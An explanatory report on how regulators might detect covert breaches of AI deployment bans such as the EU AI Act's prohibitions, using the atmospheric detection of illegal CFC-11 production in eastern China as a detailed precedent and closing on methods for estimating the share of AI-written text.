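# Detecting covert violations of AI deployment bans

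## What AI deployment bans forbid and how they can be broken in secret

An AI deployment ban forbids selling, offering or using a given AI system, or using any AI system for a given purpose. Deployment means putting a system to use, whether by selling it to others or by running it only for one's own staff. Most of these bans are recent. Some American cities stopped their police from using face recognition around 2019, and the first prohibitions in the European Union's AI Act took effect in February 2025. Researchers and AI executives have since proposed rules that would cover systems outsiders never use.

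A covert violation is a breach that the violator tries to hide from the regulator. Many breaches are not covert. The firm may have misread the law or never heard of it, and will usually say so if an official asks. Someone who knowingly breaks the rule can hide the breach by selling the product under a more innocuous description, or by running it where only employees see the screen.

### Four kinds of ban

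Some bans forbid using AI for certain purposes, whatever software is used. Article 5 of the AI Act is the main example. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine prohibited practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. The newest prohibition covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual imagery of people without their consent.

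The exact wording of a ban matters for detection because the same program is often legal in one setting and illegal in another. Emotion recognition software infers what people feel from their faces, voices or other bodily data. Employers may not use it on staff, except for medical or safety reasons. In all other areas, it is allowed but counts as "high-risk" and carries extra duties, according to the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), a May 2026 review of the bans. A call centre that uses the software on its callers therefore doesn't break the ban, but it does if it uses the same program on its agents.

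*Prohibited AI Practices*, the consolidated text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, defines social scoring more narrowly than the phrase suggests. The offence requires that someone rate people over a period of time by their social behaviour or personal characteristics, and that the score lead to bad treatment, either in a setting unrelated to the one the data came from or out of proportion to what the people did. A regulator who found the scoring software would still need evidence of what happened to the people with low scores.

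The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added the sexual-imagery bans in July 2026, with different tests for providers and deployers. In EU law, a provider is whoever develops an AI system and puts it on the market or into service under their own name. A provider is in breach if the system exists to make such material, or if making it is a foreseeable and repeatable outcome and the system lacks reasonable safeguards. A deployer is an organisation or person that uses an AI system in the course of its activities. It is in breach only if it uses the system in order to make the material, so accidental output does not count. If two advertising agencies ran the same badly guarded image generator, and staff at only one of them set out to make such images, only that agency would be breaking the rule on use.

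Some bans apply only to a city government's own agencies. In May 2019, San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted to stop the police and other city departments from using face recognition, which matches a face in a picture against a database of known people. Such a ban does not cover shops or federal agencies, and a detective who wants a match can ask a colleague in another police force to run the search.

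A government can also act against specific products. On 12 June 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, took its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline after a directive from the Trump administration, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). Masnick (2026), in *The VCs Who Screamed That Biden Would Kill Powerful AI Models*, called the result an effective ban, which fairly describes what customers experienced, but the order was narrower. It required Anthropic to suspend access by any foreign national, "whether inside or outside the United States", according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). It also covered the company's own foreign employees. The reported terms did not stop American citizens from using Fable 5, but Anthropic shut everyone out because,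 as Masnick explained, it did not know which customers were foreign nationals. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, as Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, and access began to return the next day.

Anyone can check a total shutdown of a public service by trying to log in. If Anthropic had kept serving Americans, the government would have needed to know the nationality of the person behind each account. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a note on the order by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises AI companies and their customers to consider internal controls for that purpose. Even with the public service shut down, no outsider could have confirmed that the company's foreign engineers had also lost access.

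Other limits exist only as proposals. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested in a November 2026 essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2", that the law should make leading developers wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. During the wait, the model would be on the company's own servers, and an engineer could break the rule by using it to help build the next model.

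Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute go much further in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Their draft treaty would prohibit training a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP (floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps of a computation). Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring. Companies had already exceeded the upper limit by 2025. They estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model already public that year, used about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Existing models would stay in use, so the treaty is more a ban on creating models than on deploying them, but enforcing either kind of ban involves monitoring chips. Monitors would first determine whether a set of chips was doing inference (running a trained model to produce outputs) or training a new model. Anyone with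 more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, about $500,000 of hardware in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility, so a violator would have a lot of hardware to hide.

### When the EU's bans, fines and powers began

Published accounts disagree about when the EU started to enforce Article 5. The bans, the penalties and the powers to investigate began on different days, but writers often give one date for all three. The amended legal text, in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, resolves the disagreement.

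| Date | What began to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original eight prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | The chapter on penalties, except Article 101 (fines on providers of general-purpose AI models) |
| 2 August 2026 | Everything without a date of its own, including market surveillance and Article 101 |
| 2 December 2026 | The prohibitions on non-consensual sexual imagery and child sexual abuse material |

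Sources give different start dates for fines because of Article 101. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *Early application of the AI Act* gives August 2025 as the start of the penalties chapter. Agence Europe's *AI Act obligations officially enter into force in EU* reports that the Commission can penalise AI providers only from August 2026. Both dates are right if the second refers to general-purpose models, the large models that can do many different tasks and underlie chatbots and other products. The earlier date applied to anyone who sold a banned emotion-recognition tool.

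The bans bound everyone from the earlier date, but for the first eighteen months most of the system for finding violators was missing. Member states had until 2 August 2025 to pass penalty laws and name their market surveillance authorities, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. These national bodies check AI systems already on the market and can order fixes or fines. The Act's rules on market surveillance did not apply until a year after that deadline, and in May 2026 the Commission wrote that states were still designating their authorities.

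In the same review, the Commission reported "a lack of practical experience with the prohibitions" and thought a more substantive evaluation would be possible only after the bans had applied for at least a year and common problems had begun to emerge. Member states had told it in consultations in May and June 2025, only months after the bans began, that they had little concrete data. The Commission reached the same conclusion a year later. A lack of recorded cases from this period is weak evidence of compliance, because hardly anyone had the job of recording them.

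Enforcement has since begun, and several bodies share the work. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the Commission's AI Office is responsible for systems whose provider also made the underlying general-purpose model, and for AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. The European Data Protection Supervisor oversees the EU's own institutions. National authorities are responsible for the rest, including an ordinary employer's use of a mood-detection program.

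### Who can break a ban, and why internal use is hardest to see

Selling to the public limits how well a provider can hide, because customers have to be able to find the product. App stores are often the main route to "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes, and search engines are another, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*. On 2 December 2026, the day the ban began, the Commission used a separate law on online platforms to ask Apple, Google and Meta what they were doing to keep such apps from spreading through their services. Providers can still hide their name, their location or what the app really does.

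A deployer doesn't need to advertise, so an employer can buy a lawful tool, switch on a forbidden feature and tell nobody. The Act's definition of deployer excludes people who use AI in a personal, non-professional activity, so a teenager who makes fake nudes of a classmate appears to fall outside its ban on use. Criminal law may well still apply, and the provider of the app is still exposed to liability.

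States can also violate bans. The EU definitions of provider and deployer both include public authorities, and a police force that breaks a ban may be the body that would normally investigate violations. Detection is harder under a treaty, since a government might hide a project from other governments with help from its own security services. Scher and colleagues assume low trust for this reason, and allow for the United States and China each to verify compliance independently.

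A company's internal use of AI is the hardest for a regulator to see. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal deployment as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it. When a company releases a model, users complain about it, researchers test it, journalists write about it and rivals analyse it, all without the company's permission. An internal model gets none of this attention. It may not even have a launch day, because staff can gradually go from trying it out to depending on it without any moment that anyone would call deployment.

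The law often covers such systems in principle. In the EU, "putting into service" includes supply for the provider's own use. But Kwon and Casper argue that a regulator must know a system exists before demanding information about it, and would rely on that demand to find out. Their example is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill in the US Congress that would let officials ask a developer for code, training data and model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model). A company could still run a powerful internal system in breach of the bill for years, and nobody would learn of it until an employee talked or the company released the model. California and New York require large developers to submit quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use, but the summaries come without the underlying data, and officials cannot independently check them.

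A hidden model still needs chips, electricity and staff, so Kwon and Casper's claim that internal deployment generates no external signals is too strong if taken literally. The signals they list are those a market produces. The number of witnesses also varies widely with the use. If an employer uses AI to score the moods of 300 workers, any of them might notice something odd, whereas a model that helps to design its successor may be known only to the engineers who gave it the task, who have reasons to keep quiet.

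### Noticing, attributing and proving

Catching a covert violator takes three steps, and success at one may not help with the others. Someone has to notice that violations are happening, then attribute a violation to a particular place, organisation or person. Finally, the authority has to prove the case to a legal standard against the accused's lawyers.

Whether it is hardest to notice a violation, identify who is responsible or prove it depends on the ban. A nudification app can be found in a few minutes with a search engine, but it is harder to find out who runs it. Under Amodei's waiting period, the regulator would have only a handful of known companies to suspect but would struggle to notice a violation. With emotion recognition in a call centre, the difficulty may be proving the violation. The software is on the premises, but the manager says it only ever listened to customers, and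 the authority has to show otherwise.

The standard of evidence also rises as a case proceeds. Under the European Union's 2026 amendments, the AI Office can request information on its own initiative or after a complaint, before opening an investigation. To open one, it needs "reasonable grounds to suspect" a breach. If it wants to inspect premises in a country that requires a court's permission, the judge may ask for those grounds. It must send the company its preliminary findings before issuing a non-compliance decision, which the EU's Court of Justice can review. Evidence too weak to support a decision can therefore be enough to prompt a request for information. The Office's power to impose penalties lapses five years after the infringement, or five years after it ends if it was continuous, so a violator that stops and goes undetected for that long escapes a penalty.

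The weakest evidence of a violation is a signal, which is anything observable that is more likely if a violation is taking place than if it is not. For example, if a ban covers mood detection on staff but not on callers, a call centre's invoice for mood-detection software is a signal. A false alarm is a signal that appears although no violation has taken place, such as the same invoice at a firm that analyses only its callers. How much a signal should worry a regulator depends on the base rate, which is the share of examined organisations that are violating the ban.

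The share of flagged call centres that are guilty depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of all call centres that break the rule. Suppose 100 of 10,000 call centres break the rule, a base rate of 1%, and a test flags 90% of violators and 5% of compliant centres. It flags 90 violators and 495 compliant centres, so only about 15% of the flagged centres are guilty. If 2,000 of the 10,000 were violators, the same test would flag 1,800 violators and 400 compliant centres, and about 82% of the flagged centres would be guilty.

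Nobody knows how often any of the Article 5 bans is broken. The nearest thing to a count is in the European Commission's May 2026 review, for which officials went through 3,791 incidents gathered by an OECD monitor between January 2024 and May 2025. They picked out about 30% for closer study. Roughly two thirds of those, or some 750 incidents, either fell under Article 5 or looked close enough to need checking against it. For some of these, the summaries were too short to tell whether Article 5 applied.

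This does not mean there were 750 violations, because many of the incidents happened outside Europe, and thirteen of the seventeen months came before the bans applied. The data also cannot give a violation rate, since the monitor records only incidents, not the organisations that did nothing wrong. The monitor draws mostly on press coverage, so it would miss violators who kept their violations secret.

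## How air measurements exposed illegal CFC-11 production

In May 2018, atmospheric scientists reported that someone was probably making CFC-11, a gas that destroys the ozone layer, eight years after the deadline for every country to stop. This is the best-documented discovery of a secret breach of a global ban. No government had declared the production, but the scientists inferred it from air samples taken on remote islands, mountains and ice sheets. Their method is the obvious precedent for detecting hidden AI use from a distance, if AI use leaves anything comparable to measure.

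CFC-11 was mainly used as a blowing agent, the gas that makes the bubbles in insulating foam for buildings and refrigerators. Under the Montreal Protocol, a treaty that every country has ratified, industrialised countries phased out CFCs by 1995 and developing countries by 2010 (Yang, 2024, *China’s enforcement of international environmental agreements*). Governments report their own production each year to the treaty's administrative office, the Ozone Secretariat. A member of the treaty's CFC-11 task force wrote in *With CFC-11 Success Comes a Time to Reflect (Pt.II)*, an article for the American environmental group NRDC, that nobody could check those reports without measuring the air.

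CFC-11 emissions continued after the ban because old foam leaks the gas for decades. Specialists call the CFC-11 still in foam and cooling equipment the "bank", and in 2008 it held about 1.4 million tonnes. Finding the gas in the air therefore did not prove that anyone was still producing it. Scientists could detect secret production only if emissions departed from the slow decline expected from leaking foam, so they needed a forecast of emissions under full compliance.

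### Working out emissions from the air

The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) measures CFC-11 at twelve remote sites between the Canadian Arctic and the South Pole. About once a week, when the wind is blowing from a clean direction, staff fill pairs of flasks with air and send them to a laboratory in Boulder, Colorado, where two kinds of instrument measure the CFC-11. At six of the sites, automatic instruments also test the air several times a day. In 2016, the concentration was about 230 parts per trillion (ppt), or 230 molecules of CFC-11 in every trillion molecules of air. The uncertainty in NOAA's yearly global average is only 0.1 to 0.2 ppt.

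Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, used these measurements to estimate how much the whole world was emitting. Sunlight slowly destroys CFC-11 in the stratosphere, the layer of air that contains most of the ozone. They took the gas's average lifetime to be 57.5 years, which means that 1/57.5 of the total disappears each year. The amount in the air therefore changes by whatever people emit, minus whatever sunlight destroys:

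change in amount per year = emissions − (amount ÷ lifetime)

Scientists can measure the amount and its yearly change, which leaves emissions as the only unknown. The equation uses tonnes, so they have to convert their measurements from ppt. The atmosphere contains about 1.77 × 10²⁰ moles of air (a mole is a fixed number of molecules), so 1 ppt of CFC-11 is 1.77 × 10⁸ moles. At 137 grams a mole, that is about 24,000 tonnes. The actual figure is closer to 23,000, because the concentration of CFC-11 is lower in the stratosphere than near the ground, where the sites measure it.

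| | 2002–2012 | Mid-2015 to mid-2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Average concentration | 247 ppt | 230 ppt |
| Yearly fall if nobody emitted any (concentration ÷ 57.5) | 4.3 ppt | 4.0 ppt |
| Yearly fall measured | 2.1 ppt | 1.0 ppt |
| Difference, which emissions must have made up | 2.2 ppt | 3.0 ppt |
| Emissions at 23,000 tonnes per ppt | about 51,000 tonnes a year | about 69,000 tonnes a year |
| Estimate by Montzka and colleagues | 54,000 ± 3,000 tonnes a year | 67,000 ± 3,000 tonnes a year (2014–2016) |

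Their own model was more detailed. It divided the atmosphere into three boxes (the lower air of each hemisphere, and the stratosphere) and allowed for the time air takes to move between them. They estimated the rise in emissions at 13,000 ± 5,000 tonnes a year, or about 25%, compared with 18,000 from the rough sum in the table. The rise is a small difference between two large numbers, so an error of only 0.1 ppt in the yearly fall in concentration changes the answer by 2,300 tonnes.

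The assumed lifetime of CFC-11 affects the estimated totals much more than the estimated rise. With 52 years instead of 57.5, the rough sum gives 61,000 and 79,000 tonnes, well above the figures in the table, but the rise is still about 18,000. Montzka and colleagues tried lifetimes from 43 to 67 years and found that this added only 1,500 tonnes to the uncertainty in the rise. They could therefore be fairly sure that emissions had increased, even though they were unsure of the total.

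Official production figures could not explain the change. Governments had reported making 72,600 tonnes of CFC-11 for 1995, when emissions were about 92,000 tonnes. They reported 300 tonnes for 2012 and 100 tonnes for 2014, when emissions jumped to about 69,000 tonnes.

If everyone had complied with the production ban, CFC-11 concentrations should have fallen by about 2.5 ppt a year between 2015 and 2017, but they fell by only 1.1 ppt a year, according to NOAA's fact sheet *An unexpected and persistent increases in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (2018). The forecasts had already been wrong for a decade. Emissions should have declined after 2002 as leaks from old foam shrank, but they seemed to stay flat until 2012. *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2021) later explained part of this discrepancy, finding that unusual movements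 of air in the stratosphere had masked a real decline of about 2% a year.

In 2012, either secret production or bad assumptions about foam could have explained the mismatch. The later evidence was more convincing because several independent measurements changed at about the same time.

### Testing the other explanations

Most CFC-11 comes from the Northern Hemisphere, and air takes about a year to mix across the equator. The north therefore has slightly more of the gas than the south, and the gap widens when emissions rise. After 2012, the gap grew from about 2 parts per trillion to about 3.

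Slower mixing between the hemispheres could also have widened the gap, but it could explain the whole change only if the mixing time had lengthened from 1.1 to 1.7 years. Other industrial gases would then have built up in the north as well. Montzka and colleagues checked two of them, the refrigerants HCFC-22 and HFC-134a, and concluded that the mixing time had changed by less than 10%.

The other cross-check came from the Mauna Loa Observatory in Hawaii, which pollution from Asia reaches in autumn. Every autumn from 2009, samples with more HCFC-22 also had more dichloromethane, a solvent. Eastern Asia emits large quantities of both. CFC-11 began to rise and fall with them only in 2013, as it would if someone in the same region had started releasing it.

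Computer reconstructions of the winds linked the polluted samples to eastern Asia. Both the cleaner and the more polluted samples contained air that had passed over Japan, which made Japan a less likely source. From the proportions of the gases, Montzka and colleagues made a rough estimate for China of 30,000 to 40,000 tonnes a year, but they warned that their data could not reliably identify the origin because Hawaii is too far away.

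Higher emissions could still have had causes other than illegal production. Old foam might have begun to leak faster, for example as builders tore down buildings from the 1970s. But NOAA estimated that, to explain the rise, leakage from the whole bank would have had to double in about ten years, from 3.5% to 7% a year. A wave of demolition should also have come first in rich countries, which used most of the CFC-11 in the 1970s, but American emissions fell between 2008 and 2014. Stocks outside foam were too small to matter. Chemical plants can produce some CFC-11 as a by-product of making HCFC-22, but Montzka and colleagues expected the amount to be small and the plants to capture most of it.

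Changes in the winds were harder to rule out. CFC-11 breaks down only after rising into the stratosphere, and air that has lost some of its CFC-11 there later sinks back. If this circulation weakens or shifts, concentrations near the ground can fall more slowly even if emissions haven't risen. The years in question included a strong El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific that disturbs winds around the world.

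The team therefore simulated the gas in two three-dimensional models of the atmosphere, using winds reconstructed from weather records. When they held emissions at the 2012 level, the simulated concentration fell faster than the real one and the gap between hemispheres did not grow, so the winds could not explain everything. But when they added the full estimated rise in emissions, the simulated concentration fell too slowly. Changed circulation had evidently caused part of the slowdown in the gas's decline, and they concluded that the true rise in emissions might be as little as half their estimate, or roughly 6,500 tonnes a year.

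That concession halved the possible size of the offence but did not eliminate it. In 2021 Montzka and colleagues repeated the analysis with more years of data and a second, independent network, the Advanced Global Atmospheric Gases Experiment (AGAGE), and found that the winds had mattered less than they first thought. After correcting for the winds, they found that annual emissions were 13,000 ± 7,000 tonnes higher in 2014–2018 than in 2008–2012.

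### Tracing the gas to eastern China

Remote stations are good for measuring the world's total emissions because the air that reaches them is already well mixed, but that mixing also makes it hard to locate a source. Ron Prinn, who leads AGAGE, explained in the University of Bristol's *Scientists discover the source of new CFC emissions* that the founders put the first stations far from industry to track the global background, and added stations nearer to factories later.

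The clue came from two of the nearer stations, one at Gosan on the South Korean island of Jeju and the other on Hateruma, a Japanese island close to Taiwan. When polluted air from an industrial region blows past, the instruments record a short spike above the background. The CFC-11 spikes at both stations grew after 2012. Most stations in North America and Europe recorded nothing unusual.

Scientists use inverse modelling to trace spikes in CFC-11 to where the gas was emitted. They start with the measurements and estimate which emissions best explain them, whereas an ordinary transport model predicts a station's measurements from emissions. They use weather data to calculate how strongly emissions from each upwind region would have affected each sample.

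Suppose there are only two regions, A and B, and a station takes two samples (the numbers here are invented). On Monday the air came mostly over A. Each thousand tonnes a year from A would add 1 ppt to the sample, and each thousand from B would add 0.5. The station measures 8 ppt above background. On Tuesday the wind has turned, so that A adds only 0.2 ppt per thousand tonnes and B adds 1, and the station measures 7 ppt above background. That gives two equations:

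A + 0.5B = 8

0.2A + B = 7

The only solution is A = 5 and B = 6, so region A emits 5,000 tonnes a year and region B emits 6,000. Separating the two regions' emissions required samples taken in different winds, because Monday's 8 ppt alone could have come entirely from A.

Real inversions have many more regions and samples, and the measurements and wind data contain errors, so no set of emissions fits perfectly. Modellers usually start with a plausible map of emissions and adjust it until it agrees with the measurements as well as the errors allow. If air from a region never reaches a station, that region has a zero in every equation. The model can assign it any emissions without affecting the fit, so the estimate for that region remains the modeller's starting guess.

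Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, applied this method to the Gosan and Hateruma data. Modelling groups in Bristol, at the UK Met Office, in Switzerland and at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology took part in the analysis. They found that eastern mainland China emitted 7,000 ± 3,000 tonnes a year more in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, more than doubling its emissions. This increase made up at least 40 to 60% of the global rise, and most of it came from in and around Shandong and Hebei provinces.

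Rigby and colleagues found no significant increase in CFC-11 emissions from any other country in eastern Asia, or from other parts of the world where the data allowed a regional estimate. Old foam in China contained far too little CFC-11 to explain the rise. New production was the most likely explanation, at least until the end of 2017, when their data stopped.

Luck played a part in locating the source. Dialogue Earth's *How we traced ‘mystery emissions’ of CFCs back to eastern China*, written by members of the team, says that the puzzle would have remained unsolved if the main sources had been a few hundred kilometres further west or south in China. The same is true of sources in India, Russia, South America and most of Africa. The global network would still have shown that someone was cheating, but air measurements could not have identified the country.

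### Evidence from the factories

Air samples could narrow the source to two provinces but could not identify a company. The Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group that investigates environmental crime, had already contacted foam makers and chemical suppliers in China within weeks of the 2018 announcement. Eighteen companies reported illegal use of CFC-11, according to EIA's *Major Climate Win*, and many told investigators that they preferred it because it was cheaper and worked better. EIA later sent foam samples to laboratories, which found CFC-11 in them. The New York Times also reported that Chinese manufacturers were using the gas.

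The interviews also suggested a motive, which air measurements could not do. According to Yang, EIA theorized that new Chinese fire and energy rules in 2012 had increased demand for insulating foam just as the treaty began to restrict HCFC-141b, the legal replacement for CFC-11. On this theory, the replacement became expensive and small foam makers secretly went back to CFC-11. EIA estimated the resulting emissions at 10,300 to 12,200 tonnes a year for 2012–2017. That is close to the global rise of 13,000 tonnes that Montzka and colleagues had published, but EIA knew their figure when it made its estimate, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

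China at first rejected the accusation. EIA had given the authorities the names of companies in June and early July 2018. By the time delegates to the treaty met on 11 July, Chinese officials had followed up on nineteen firms. They had found no evidence of CFC-11 at nine, were waiting for test results from one and were still investigating the other nine. The delegation praised the scientists' work but denounced EIA's report as baseless. It also suggested that scientists warn the governments concerned before publishing in future, so that enforcement could start sooner. Such a warning would also have given the violators' own government the first chance to deal with the matter quietly.

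Between August and October 2018, China's environment ministry inspected 1,172 companies. It found products containing CFC-11 at ten of them and discovered two production sites, with 29.9 tonnes between them. That November, China told the other parties that its system for monitoring ozone-depleting substances was "extremely weak". The ministry inspected another 656 enterprises in eleven provinces from June to August 2019. EIA reports that it demolished one illegal production site and caught sixteen enterprises using CFC-11.

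These results confirm that companies were breaking the law but explain little of the emissions. The 29.9 tonnes are less than 0.5% of the 7,000 extra tonnes a year that Rigby and colleagues traced to eastern China. Inspectors caught about 1% of the companies they visited in 2018 and 2% in 2019. Without the air measurements, an official could reasonably have concluded from these inspections that a few small workshops were cheating and that the problem was minor.

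The shortfall may have several causes. The story had been in the news for months before inspectors arrived, so anyone making CFC-11 had time to stop or move. Yang adds that monitoring was focused on the wrong companies. About fifty registered firms produced ozone-depleting substances in China, under strict quotas and frequent inspection. The foam industry that was buying the illegal gas consisted of many small and medium-sized businesses, and inspecting them all as closely would have cost too much. All three production sites that the two campaigns uncovered were small underground operations outside the quota system.

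The gas was also hard to recognise. Suppliers mixed CFC-11 into a liquid called "white agent", which foam makers buy ready-blended, so an inspector had to test the liquid to know what it contained. Officials had not expected the gas to come back, and they had neither the equipment to find it nor suitable penalties for using it. As late as September 2019, the ministry had to issue a legal opinion clarifying that the offence of producing without a permit covered substances that China had already phased out.

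The ministry has since given inspectors portable detectors and offered rewards to people who report violations. It also monitored production of carbon tetrachloride, the raw material for CFC-11. Only sixteen enterprises in China produced it, so monitoring them was far more manageable than checking every foam maker in the country. The ministry sent supervisors to all sixteen and installed equipment to track their output in real time.

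### The fall in 2019

The emissions fell almost as abruptly as they had risen. Montzka and colleagues estimated that the world emitted 52,000 tonnes of CFC-11 in 2019, which was 18,000 ± 6,000 tonnes less than in 2018 and about the same as in 2008–2012. By early 2020 the concentration was falling by 1% a year, faster than either measuring network had recorded in any year since the 1970s.

The measurements used as cross-checks also reversed. The difference in CFC-11 concentration between the hemispheres shrank from almost 3 ppt to about 2 ppt. At Mauna Loa, CFC-11 stopped varying with the other industrial gases in autumn 2019, although those gases still varied with one another and the winds still brought air from eastern Asia. If circulation or leaking foam had caused the original rise, it would be hard to explain why all these measurements returned to normal together so soon after governments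 began looking for those responsible. The change came too early for the pandemic to have caused it.

Measurements at Gosan and Hateruma, close to the source, showed that eastern China emitted 5,000 tonnes of CFC-11 in 2019, about 10,000 tonnes less than its annual average for 2014–2017 and slightly less than before 2013. This drop accounted for about 60% of the worldwide fall, plus or minus 30 percentage points.

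The stations also detected carbon tetrachloride, which is connected with CFC-11 manufacture, and CFC-12, which the same process can produce. Emissions of both from eastern China were higher than expected after 2013. This is further evidence of new production, since old foam leaking CFC-11 would not release carbon tetrachloride.

Both gases, however, began to decline one to two years before CFC-11 did, which suggests that production was already falling in 2017 or 2018. If it began falling in 2017, publicity cannot have started the decline, because the scientists did not announce their discovery until May 2018. Exposure and the inspections may well have ended what remained of the trade, and Montzka and colleagues think that enforcement after 2017 probably explains the fall in emissions.

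Some illegal production may have continued into 2019. Emissions had returned to their earlier level, but they should have fallen below it because old foam had less CFC-11 left to leak. Montzka and colleagues compared the 2019 total with several forecasts of what a compliant world would have emitted and found an excess of 2,000 to 24,000 tonnes, depending on the forecast. Some of this excess may have leaked from recently made foam. Because foam retains much of its blowing agent, they estimated that producers had secretly made between 25,000 and 100,000 tonnes a year from 2013 to 2018, considerably more than had escaped. Between 90,000 and 725,000 tonnes of this CFC-11 remained in products at the start of 2020 and will leak for decades.

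### Slow signals and unmonitored regions

Scientists published evidence of the rise in emissions about five years after it began. Tracing part of the gas to eastern China took another year, until 2019, the first year in which emissions were back to normal. This was slow for a violation involving thousands of tonnes of a gas that scientists were already measuring every week.

Much of the delay was unavoidable. An extra 13,000 tonnes a year raises the global concentration by only about 0.6 ppt a year. NOAA's instruments could detect that, but ordinary variation in the winds can shift the yearly change by about 0.5 ppt in either direction. After one year, nobody could have distinguished illegal production from this natural variation. After three years, the extra gas had raised the concentration by well over 1 ppt, concentrations in the two hemispheres had diverged, and the Hawaiian samples had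 shown the same pattern several autumns in a row. Montzka and colleagues submitted their paper in November 2017, and peer review and publication took another six months.

To raise the alarm sooner, scientists would have had to accept weaker evidence. They would have been right to raise it in 2014, after a single abnormal year, but doing so after every abnormal year for every gas would have produced many false alarms. Wrongly accusing a country of breaking the treaty could also have made governments slower to believe the next accusation.

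Eastern China accounted for at least 40 to 60% of the rise in CFC-11 emissions. Nobody has attributed the rest, which may have come from other parts of China or from countries that no station covers. The task force member who wrote for NRDC concluded that we will never have a complete picture. Yang points out that China avoided any formal finding against it and any penalty under the treaty. The treaty's members chose instead to settle the matter through pressure and cooperation.

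Since then the treaty's members have talked a good deal about filling the gaps in the network. In 2024 they approved $400,000 to assess possible sites for new stations, but not to build them. In November 2025 they asked the secretariat to continue evaluating sites, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVII/1*, and they discussed a fund for pilot projects. In July 2026, more than eight years after the discovery, their working group was still considering possible pilot sites, IISD reported.

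Measurements of hydrofluorocarbons, which the treaty also controls, disagree with what governments report too, and how to deal with the discrepancies was among the most contentious subjects at the November 2025 meeting, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025). Paper records do little to settle such disputes. EIA (2025) noted that countries need only report that they have a licensing system for trade in these chemicals, and that nobody independently verifies whether it works.

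Meanwhile, the existing network has come under threat. A June 2025 US budget proposal would have eliminated NOAA's climate laboratories and ended funding for Mauna Loa, Eos reported. Lawmakers drafted spending bills that rejected the cuts to NOAA, SpaceDaily reported in January 2026. That April, the administration again proposed closing the monitoring laboratory, according to Machine Herald (2026), an AI-written site. The laboratory was still operating in mid-June, when its director published NOAA's *GML Response to Panel Review Recommendations* (2026), a reply to an outside review. In September, the World Meteorological Organization warned that the ability to track the ozone layer's long-term recovery was disappearing, according to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026).

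## Whether AI use leaves a trace that can be measured in aggregate

Five conditions made the secret production of CFC-11 detectable from a distance. The gas leaks into the air whatever the producer does. It lasts for decades and spreads around the world, so a few stations can sample everybody's emissions. Lawful new production was close to zero, and scientists could forecast roughly how emissions would fall if everyone complied. Outsiders owned the instruments. AI use comes close to meeting these conditions only when it produces something that people publish, and even then there is usually so much lawful use that it hides the unlawful use.

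### Comparing AI use with CFC-11

A company that runs an AI model largely controls what leaves the building, whereas foam makers cannot stop their foam from leaking gas. The chips use electricity and give off heat, but the output goes only where the company sends it. For example, if a call centre uses AI to score its agents' moods, the scores may appear only on a manager's screen. Published text and images are the exception, because the people who make them want others to see them.

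Published text also lasts, but it doesn't mix the way gases do in the atmosphere. A flask of air from a remote island contains gas from factories all over the world, but a sample of biomedical papers contains no information about call centres, so a regulator would need a separate sample for every sector. Text is often easier to trace, because it gives its author's name, employer and country, whereas scientists needed years of wind data to trace CFC-11 to eastern China.

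The biggest difference is that most AI use is legal, and there is a great deal of it, whereas anyone making CFC-11 in quantity was almost certainly breaking the ban. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that about one in four crawlable web pages (those that automated programs can download) contained AI-generated text in August 2026. The share had grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 points a year over the previous two years.

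The expected trend is also hard to estimate. Writing from before November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, gives a good forecast of how people would write without AI, but most bans leave some AI use legal. The regulator therefore needs to know how much AI use there would be if everyone obeyed the ban. Scientists could estimate the equivalent figure for CFC-11 emissions from the leak rate of old foam, but regulators have no similar measure for AI use.

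Outsiders can download and analyse public text, but the records of who used which model, and for what, belong to AI companies and their customers, some of whom may be violating the ban.

### Estimating the share of AI-written text

The closest AI equivalent to air monitoring is estimating how much of a large body of writing came from language models, without judging any single document. Models overuse certain words, such as "meticulous". One reviewer may like the word, but thousands are unlikely to take it up in the same year by coincidence.

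If a body of text is a mixture of human and AI writing, the frequency of any word in it is

observed = (1 − α) × human + α × AI

where α is the share of AI text, and "human" and "AI" are the word's frequencies in each kind of writing. Rearranging the equation gives

α = (observed − human) ÷ (AI − human)

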